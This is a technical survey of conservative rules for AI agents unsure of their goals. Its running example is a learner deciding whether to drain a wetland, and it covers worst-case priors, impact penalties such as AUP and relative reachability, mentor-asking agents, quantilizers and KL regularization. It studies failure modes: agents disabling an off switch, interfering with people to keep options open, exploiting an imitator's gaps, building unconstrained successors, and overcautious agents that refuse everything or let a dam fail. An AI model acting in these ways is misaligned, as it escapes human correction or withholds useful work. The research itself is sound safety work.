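| Planner | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the goal |
|---|---|---|
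| Average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL, $\lambda = 0.15$ | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The careful arm avoided the region without doing worse at its task, but results varied greatly between runs, and Javed and colleagues used only three training seeds. They also used very different values of $\lambda$ for different tasks: 0.15 here, 0.3 for an Atari boxing game and 0.8 for a robot that picked up trash. For the last two, they reported whichever value worked best, but a learner facing an irreversible action can't try several values first.

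### Leaving some probabilities open

Designers may trust some of their probabilities and not others. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, lets an agent average over the uncertainty it can quantify and take the worst case over the rest, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

For the wetland, the designers could say that $p$ lies somewhere between 0.001 and 0.2. The learner would evaluate each option at the least favorable value in this range. At $p = 0.2$, draining is worth −12 and waiting is worth 7.2, so the learner waits. Since both values fall as $p$ rises, only the upper end of the range matters, and the learner waits whenever that end is above 1/101. The designers no longer need an accurate prior, only an upper limit that isn't too low.

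Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. Each hypothesis consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $c$ and an offset $b$, and assigns a plan with return $f$ the value $c\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. The agent chooses the plan with the highest minimum value across its hypotheses. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected return to the offset instead of discarding it. Without this step, an agent that plans for the worst case could abandon a good plan halfway through.

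Aryal and colleagues' main safety test has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns each arm's payoff in the ordinary Bayesian way, but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. They compared it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

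| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times higher, because it kept choosing the arm with the lower reward. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely designers are to be as wrong as in the third row, where the prior assigns a 1 percent probability to a danger present in 99 percent of worlds.

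The infra-Bayesian agent still had a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs in the risky worlds. At the start, it couldn't tell which arm gave more reward, and therefore which was dangerous, so both had the same worst case and it had to try them. Planning for the worst doesn't prevent irreversible harm when every available option carries the same risk.

### When every option has a terrible worst case

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they can forbid everything. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that won't cross red flooring in case it is lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

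The problem gets worse as the prior gets broader. Under a simplicity prior, some program assigns a huge loss to harvesting a field, another to leaving it unharvested, and another to asking the farmer. If the designers bound all utilities below at −100, every option, including doing nothing, can have a worst case of −100. The learner then has no basis for choosing, so it isn't even reliably passive.

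The worst-case rule's choice also depends on where each candidate utility function's zero is set. Adding 200 to every utility under $U_2$ doesn't change the choice of a learner that maximizes the average. But draining is then worth 10 under $U_1$ and 100 under $U_2$, while waiting is worth 9 and 200. The lowest value is now 10 for draining and 9 for waiting, so a learner following the worst-case rule drains the wetland.

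Both problems require a baseline, a reference point that gets the same value under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot stays where it is when it is very uncertain. If the baseline is the behavior that the stated reward produced in training, the robot tries to behave similarly in the new environment. The second baseline worked best in their preliminary tests, probably because the test maps were very similar to the training map.

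Brown and colleagues compare the agent's performance with a demonstrator's under each candidate utility function. In one of their grid worlds, the demonstrator walked only on white cells, so the agent didn't know how bad red cells were. Without the comparison, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be bad too. With the comparison, it avoided red cells completely, because any penalty for white cells applied to the demonstrator as well.

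Falling back on a baseline is safe only if the baseline itself is safe. Suppose repairing a leaking dam is worth 50 under $U_1$ and −1 under $U_2$, because the work disturbs nesting birds. If the baseline is doing nothing, a learner following the worst-case rule lets the dam fail rather than risk a loss of 1.

Minimax regret handles this case better. Its baseline is the best available option under each candidate, so the largest regret is 1 for repairing the dam and 50 for doing nothing, and the learner repairs the dam. But this baseline depends on which options are available. Suppose a developer makes the wetland learner an offer, open only today, that is worth 200 under $U_1$ and −250 under $U_2$. The largest regret is now 250 for accepting, 190 for draining without the developer and 191 for waiting. The learner rejects the offer and drains the wetland, though without the offer it would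 have waited.

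## Penalties for closing off options

A worst-case rule protects the wetland only if some candidate utility function assigns low utility to draining it. Another kind of conservative rule doesn't need such a candidate. The agent pursues one stated goal, and its designers subtract a penalty from its reward when an action changes how well it could still pursue other goals. Breaking a machine, for example, interferes with many goals, and the true goal is probably one of them.

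Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the best-known version, attainable utility preservation (AUP). They expect designers to state the reward wrongly and correct it later, which helps only if the agent can still achieve what the corrected reward asks for. The designers provide the main reward function $R$ and $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. In state $s$, the agent scores an action $a$ as

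$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{C(s)} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary function $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that function as well as possible. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing for one step. The scale $C(s)$, such as the average of $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, expresses the change as a share of what was attainable. The weight $\lambda$ roughly reflects how wrong the designers think $R$ might be.

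### The auxiliary functions as a second prior

Suppose the agent pursues only $U_1$, so draining the wetland gains 10. The designers give it 20 auxiliary functions and set the scale to 1. Draining lowers the attainable value of one function by 100 and doesn't affect the other 19. The average change is 5, so draining is worth $10 - 5\lambda$. The agent drains the wetland at $\lambda = 1$, where this is 5, but not at $\lambda = 3$, where it is −5.

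The auxiliary set therefore acts as a second prior. If a value learner assigns probability $p$ to $U_2$, it values draining at $10 - 110p$, which equals $10 - 5\lambda$ when $p = \lambda/22$. With one affected function in 20, setting $\lambda = 1$ has the same effect on the value of draining as a prior of about 4.5 percent on $U_2$. If draining affected only one function in 200, $\lambda$ would have to be above 20 to save the wetland, and if it affected none, no value of $\lambda$ would be enough.

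Unlike a prior, the penalty doesn't give the agent a reason to wait for evidence. At $p = 0.045$, the wetland learner waits. The AUP agent at $\lambda = 1$ drains immediately, because waiting a period would reduce the value of draining to 4.5 without reducing the penalty. At $\lambda = 3$, it never drains unless the designers change the penalty, even if people later confirm that $U_1$ is true.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) adds the missing evidence with a game in which a person tells the agent the true reward function after some time. Turner (2022) writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the agent solves this game by maximizing its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. The wetland learner does much the same. If the AUP agent expected its designers to confirm $U_1$ and remove the penalty after one period,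 waiting would be worth 9, and the agent would wait at any $\lambda$ above 0.2.

The penalty doesn't avoid the problem of units either. If the designers multiply $U_1$ by 10 and keep $\lambda$ at 3, draining is worth 85, so the agent drains.

### Reachable states and future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure options by the states an agent can still reach. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can't get there. The penalty for being in $x$ instead of a baseline state $x'$ is

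$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\rho(x',y) - \rho(x,y),\, 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. This is close to AUP with one auxiliary function for each state, except that it counts only losses.

A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. An agent that had to cut down a tree for its task would get no further penalty for draining a wetland.

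Relative reachability usually distinguishes large effects from small ones, but giving every state equal weight can still result in a small penalty for a large harm. Suppose states differ only in whether the wetland exists and whether each of ten matches is unburned. If the agent drains the wetland first, it loses access to half of all states, for a penalty of about 0.5. If it burns all the matches first, it can reach only one state in 1,024, and draining the wetland then adds a penalty of about 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback. The designers would then need to know which states matter, as they do when they write a prior.

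In a later paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for what it could still do after its current task. They imagine that someone then gives it a new task, drawn from a distribution $F$. When the current task ends in state $x$, the extra reward is

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of future tasks and $V_i(x)$ is higher the sooner the agent could complete task $i$. At earlier steps, the agent gets a fraction of this amount. Each task is to reach a particular state, and $F$ is a uniform prior over those states.

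This reward can make an agent interfere with other people to keep options open. Suppose a farmer is about to turn his own pond into a field. If the agent stops him, it can still complete a future task that needs the pond, and the field can still be made later. A two-state example in the paper has this structure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has an incentive to stop the farmer unless future tasks that need the field are at least 100 times as likely as those that need the pond. The wetland learner would use the same threshold if the gain and the harm were equal.

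### Why the penalty needs a baseline

To prevent interference, designers can compare the agent's options with those it would have had by default. In the future-tasks method, the agent gets credit for a task only if a hypothetical agent that had done nothing could also complete it. The farmer would have filled in his pond anyway, so tasks that need the pond no longer earn credit. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, the method removes any incentive to depart from the default just to earn this credit.

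Their earlier paper compares three baselines:

- **The starting state.** The agent gets a penalty for changes other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
- **Doing nothing from the start.** This removes the reason to take the sushi but can cause "offsetting". The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.
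- **Doing nothing for the latest step only.** Once the agent has saved the vase, an intact vase is the new default, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

AUP uses the last of these. It also penalizes gains in attainable value, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve under almost every auxiliary function, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties, using doing nothing from the start as the baseline. The agents disabled an off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes.

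### Results in small and larger environments

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary functions and $\lambda = 0.67$.

| The agent has to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling its off switch | fails | fails | passes |
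| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

Five random functions were enough in the crate test, although none was designed to protect the crate. This supports the idea that an action which makes one goal harder to achieve often makes many others harder too. The comparison is weaker evidence about the difference between AUP and relative reachability, because relative reachability used doing nothing from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopts AUP's choices on both.

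The future-tasks method did well in similar tests. In the sushi restaurant, the agent interfered in every episode when the method had no baseline and in none when it had one. Another test used a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, which the agent could finish only by taking irreversible actions. An agent that used a neural network to estimate its future options caused 1.04 side effects per episode, while agents with no extra reward or a reward only for reversibility caused 3.

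Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent was rewarded for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. AUP used only one auxiliary function, a network trained on random play that summarized what the agent saw in a single number.

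| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, many green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar |

The agent reduced damage to the green patterns without any information about them, which is encouraging for designers who fail to specify everything an agent should protect. But it still caused a quarter to three-quarters of the usual damage. Using four or eight auxiliary functions gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers.

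These scores also cover only the agent's behavior after training. It explored and trained for 1.1 million steps before the penalty applied, and Turner and colleagues warn that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training. An agent that can drain only one wetland would need to know its auxiliary values before it acts.

### Choosing the weight

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights in each environment and kept the one that scored best by the designers' true preferences. Designers who have misstated their goal can't choose a weight this way. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead used the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task, which designers can find without knowing about the harm.

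Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. An action becomes worthwhile when $\lambda$ falls below the action's reward divided by its average effect on the auxiliary functions. This ratio is 2 for draining the wetland. If harvesting a field earns a reward of 5 and has an average effect of 0.5, its ratio is 10, so designers who stop at $\lambda = 9$ get the harvest and keep the wetland. The method fails if the useful task has a lower ratio than the harmful one.

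Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. After action $t$, someone observes a harm $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the average harm the designers will tolerate and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the default action, which they assume is harmless. The average harm over the first $T$ actions is then at most

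$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. It helps when danger varies over time. In one grid world, wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjusted weight led to less harm in summer than a fixed weight (61 versus 88). In winter it led to more harm (55 versus 19), but the agent visited more cells (36 versus 19).

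The guarantee offers little protection against a single irreversible action. Suppose an agent meets a series of wetlands, draining each one counts as a harm of 1, and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_0 = 0$. Each draining raises $\lambda$ by 0.095, so the agent drains 22 wetlands before $\lambda$ passes 2. After that, $\lambda$ falls slightly each time the agent leaves a wetland alone, and the agent drains about one in 20 indefinitely. If $\lambda_0 = 2$, the agent spares the first wetland but drains the second. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

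### Objections and replies

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) consider the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but argue that important problems remain.

**Random functions may ignore what people value.** A road-building machine can build as many roads after draining the wetland as before, so a set of road-building goals would hardly reflect the loss. The usual reply is that attainable values tend to rise and fall together, as the crate and SafeLife results suggest, but these are values that the agent itself can attain. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) similarly contrasts AUP, which protects one agent's options, with protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene.

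Designers can choose more relevant functions. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using what it has learned about those tasks in the penalty for a more ambitious one. For the wetland, however, someone would have to think of a task that involves wildlife. Designers could have a language model propose the tasks, but if the same model also supplied the prior and left out wildlife both times, neither the prior nor the penalty would protect it.

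**Delayed harm can largely escape the penalty.** Suppose the agent opens a sluice gate and the wetland empties over the following week. Opening the gate hardly changes the attainable value, because an agent pursuing wildlife could close it a moment later. Once the gate is open, the wetland empties by default, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it open. Dividing the draining into 100 equal steps doesn't by itself avoid the penalty, because each step lowers the affected function by 1 and the total is still $5\lambda$, apart from discounting.

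The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent opened the gate and then did nothing for many steps. Turner and colleagues' planning agents made such predictions, and a version of AUP without them disabled its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that if the agent has to open the gate to let a boat through, it still gets the full penalty immediately and no credit for closing the gate afterward. AUP would even penalize closing it, because the new default is an open gate. They therefore recommend comparing with doing nothing from the start, but that baseline can bring back offsetting.

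**Useful irreversible actions become harder.** For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a ban. If draining were worth 20 under $U_1$, the AUP agent would drain even at $\lambda = 3$. But it would also drain if the value were 20 only because the designers had overstated the value of farmland.

Penalizing gains can also stop an agent from preventing a disaster. Suppose that if the leaking dam from the previous section failed, the attainable value of each of the 20 auxiliary functions would fall by 100. Repairing the dam is worth 50 under $U_1$ but changes the average attainable value by 100 compared with doing nothing. With a scale of 1, the AUP agent lets the dam fail at any $\lambda$ above 0.5. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it wouldn't penalize the repair for keeping those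 options open, but ignoring gains also weakens the protection of the off switch.

An agent can also avoid a penalty for causing harm if the default is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task.

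## Asking, abstaining and staying close to a trusted policy

Penalties and worst-case rules use only what the designers gave the agent beforehand. If the designers forgot about wildlife, someone who knows the wetland could still mention the animals there before the learner drains it. But a learner that follows Dewey's rule asks only if it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the drawbacks of asking, and it bases this estimate on its prior.

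Suppose a farmer can tell the learner immediately which candidate is true. As in the off-switch game, his answer is worth at most $100p$ to the learner. At $p = 0.005$ this is 0.5, so if asking lowers utility by 0.6, the learner drains without asking. If the farmer is right only three times out of four, his answer is worth 0.13, because it can at most persuade the learner to wait for better evidence. If $U_2$ is not among the candidates, $p$ is zero and the learner never gives up any utility for an answer.

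Several researchers have designed agents whose decision to consult a mentor (a trusted human or policy) depends less on their own estimate of what an answer is worth.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized reinforcement learner that doesn't know its environment. It has a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent does the following:

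1. It collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. This worst case is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world.
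4. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor from whatever situation it is in, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

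Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the draining of a wetland. For the true environment $\mu$, the set of models also contains a copy, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against the copy relative to $\mu$ before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the copy, causing $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor does is at least

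$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is the weight of the copy relative to it.

This could protect the wetland even if nobody had thought of wildlife, but it requires a very high $\beta$. If the true environment has a weight of 0.01 and the copy has a thousandth of that, a 95 percent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with more weight on the true environment. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999975 would be enough.

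The true environment must also be among the models, and the agent must be able to compute, within the time and memory allowed for its models, whether $E$ has happened. The theorem covers only the first occurrence of $E$. Once the mentor has drained one wetland, "draining a wetland" has a precedent, and the theorem protects a second wetland only if some other description of the event, such as "draining a wetland with nesting cranes", is still unprecedented.

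### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from the prior. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a large negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects that trying something new would gain it little and could bring a large loss. It maximizes expected reward, except that a mentor takes over whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below.

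If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, the predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$, which is −1 or less whenever $q$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 399$, a 0.5 percent chance of disaster is enough to bring the value that low. The agent avoids an action that carries this risk, and if all its options do, it hands over control.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. This happens at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor then acts for a number of steps that grows slowly with $t$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ over $T$ steps, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 10,000 of the first million steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mentors' random turns take up about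 19 percent of the agent's time around the millionth step and about 3 percent around the billionth.

The safety result is that the agent's own policy never causes an event $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's history whether $E$ has happened, and $C$ is a constant. For a given $L$, the result covers only low-complexity events, meaning those with short programs. Recognizing a drained wetland from camera images might take a long program. If it takes 30 bits more than recognizing a pressed button, $L$ has to be about a billion times larger.

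A larger $L$ also allows more interruptions, because Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to $L$. With $L = 399$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 277,000 over the agent's lifetime. In return, a larger $L$ protects against the agent repeating an event that mentors have caused. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors have to cause it 36 times before the agent's own policy can.

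Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. Restoring a wetland would be as forbidden as draining one, unless a mentor had already restored one. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. No computer can run the agent exactly, and they have not tested an approximation.

### When an agent can stop asking

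An agent that asks its mentor about everything is safe if the mentor is safe, but it is not very useful. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when an agent can ask less and less often without causing a catastrophe. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs over all steps. It never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

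The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The maximum loss from copying is proportional to the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. The right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in the others, and a wrong action adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove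 that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows.

The result changes if the mentor follows a learnable policy. Suppose a farmer drains a marsh only if its bird count is below some threshold. After he has answered questions about 99 randomly chosen marshes, there is only about a 2 percent chance that the next marsh's count falls between the highest count at which he drained and the lowest at which he refused. More generally, the agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class must not be flexible enough to fit every pattern of answers. Plaut and colleagues' agent keeps a weighted set of policies from the class and usually follows one of them. It asks for help if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take.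 Both its total added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking then approach zero as the number of steps grows.

In that model, the agent and the mentor are evaluated on the same sequence of situations, so the agent isn't penalized if its actions lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and adds ordinary rewards. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without a mentor to ask, an agent can't tell which is which until it has tried one.

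They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's performance test, which compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. An agent that had already drained the wetland could pass that test by managing the dry land as well as the mentor would. Under the stricter test, the loss of the wetland counts against the agent at every later step.

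Even so, Plaut and colleagues show that the agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking both fall to zero. The proof relies on the agent copying the mentor so closely that it ends up in similar situations. The number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring other factors, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension and 534,000 for ten. It also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly and observe each situation completely.

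### Abstaining without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that cannot ask for help. It can always either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations get further from that one.

The agent stays safe by abstaining in every situation outside a trusted region. Inside the region, it tries the policy and stops using it wherever the results are clearly bad. For situations drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average loss compared with the best choices falls to zero.

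But no agent can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose that over 1,000 steps, the policy earns either 1 at every step or −999 at every step, and the agent doesn't know which and can't find out by abstaining. Trying the policy once might lose 999, while always abstaining might forgo 1,000.

The trusted region also grows with the number of steps the agent expects to take, because a longer lifetime can make up for a larger mistake. If rewards can fall by 10 for each unit of distance, an agent that expects to take about 22,000 steps will try the policy at a distance of 10, where its reward might fall by nearly 100, which is enough to lose the wetland. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an agent in their model can recover from any error if its lifetime is long enough, and suggest studying permanent traps instead.

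Abstaining also has to be harmless. An agent that abstains from repairing the leaking dam in the earlier example doesn't get a safe reward of 0.

### Staying close to what a trusted policy does

An agent can also limit harm by choosing only among actions that a trusted policy might take. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy.

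Suppose a trusted farmer would drain the wetland one time in 1,000 and otherwise wait. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that ranks draining first drains 1 percent of the time. If $U_2$ is true, this raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 1, compared with 100 for a learner that always drains. The expected loss can rise at most tenfold under any utility function, including one missing from the prior. But if the farmer would drain 10 percent of the time, the quantilizer always drains. The limit also weakens if the agent applies the rule separately to each step of a plan, because a particular sequence of ten steps could become up to ten billion times as likely. The rule therefore works better on whole plans.

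Kullback-Leibler (KL) regularization instead penalizes the agent for departing from a base policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which here measures, in bits, how badly the base policy predicts the agent's actions. A policy that always drains has a divergence of about 10 bits if the base policy drains one time in 1,000, and an infinite divergence if the base policy never drains. Developers use this penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Their base policy is usually a model that imitates people, because they can't write down a person's policy.

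*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that replacing the trusted policy with an imitator can remove the protection. Suppose the farmer never drains wetlands, but an imitator with limited data gives draining a probability of 0.5 percent. An agent that also drains 0.5 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the farmer. The imitator may still be an excellent predictor of the farmer, with an error of less than 0.01 bits.

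The problem is worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior. For every model of the farmer, the prior includes another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximizes the agent's reward. If the second model's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first model's weight, and nothing the farmer does before the event changes this ratio. After the event, the agent can maximize its reward for the rest of its lifetime with a total divergence of about 20 bits from the imitator. Even a limit of 2 bits would let it do so about 13 percent of the time. These hypotheses let the agent behave in ways the farmer never would, whereas similar ones make Cohen and Hutter's agent avoid unprecedented events, because that agent plans for the worst.

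More data hardly helps, because the bound depends on the complexity of the reward, the event and a few other quantities, but not directly on how long the imitator has watched the farmer. The simplest events that haven't happened yet do become more complex over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Limiting total variation distance, another measure of the difference between policies, is worse still. A limit of 0.05 would let the agent drain 5 percent of the time even if the base policy matched the farmer's exactly.

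Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a penalty for departing from Mixtral, an openly available model. They report that Mixtral seldom ruled out simple behaviors and that the trained agent exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. They consider the systems of the time too weak to show the full theoretical failure. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person it imitates would do, instead of spreading probability over everything it can't exclude. In theory, this would restore the protection the penalty is meant to give, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run.

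### From unknown environments to unknown utility functions

Most of these theorems don't concern agents that are unsure about their utility function, so applying them to a value learner takes extra assumptions.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What a value learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism and Golden Handcuffs | Unknown environments, with rewards the agent observes | Candidates that treat unprecedented events as disasters |
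| Asking in unfamiliar situations | Every payoff function that allows local generalization | A measure of similarity that reflects the true utility function |
| Abstaining without a mentor | Unknown rewards that the agent observes after acting | A way to observe utility, and a harmless default |
| Quantilizing | Every utility function | A base policy that rarely does serious harm |

For a pessimistic learner, designers could add a candidate utility function that matches $U_1$ until the learner drains a wetland, then assigns the worst possible utility to everything afterward. If people's choices before the draining didn't count against this candidate, and $\beta$ were high enough to include it, the learner would consult its mentor about the wetland even if $U_2$ weren't a candidate. The candidates would also need a common scale with the same lowest value.

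The result about asking less often is harder to transfer to value learners. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent always receives some positive reward, which refutes any model in which all further reward is zero. A value learner doesn't observe utility, so it might never rule out a candidate utility function that assigns zero value to everything it can do. If this candidate stayed in the set, the pessimistic value would always be zero and the mentor would have to choose every action.

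The agents that ask in unfamiliar situations transfer more easily, because they never observe payoffs. Their guarantee covers the true utility function without a prior over candidates, as long as similar situations call for similar actions under that function. But the omission that spoiled the list of candidates can also spoil the measure of similarity. If the agent's description of a marsh includes its size and depth but not its wildlife, a marsh with rare birds looks identical to one that the farmer drained last year, and the agent drains it without asking.

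### A mentor who is safe and available

An agent that closely imitates a mentor also copies the mentor's mistakes. If a mentor makes an irreversible mistake in one decision out of 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 decisions is 63 percent. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor will run nearly the same risk. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the agent.

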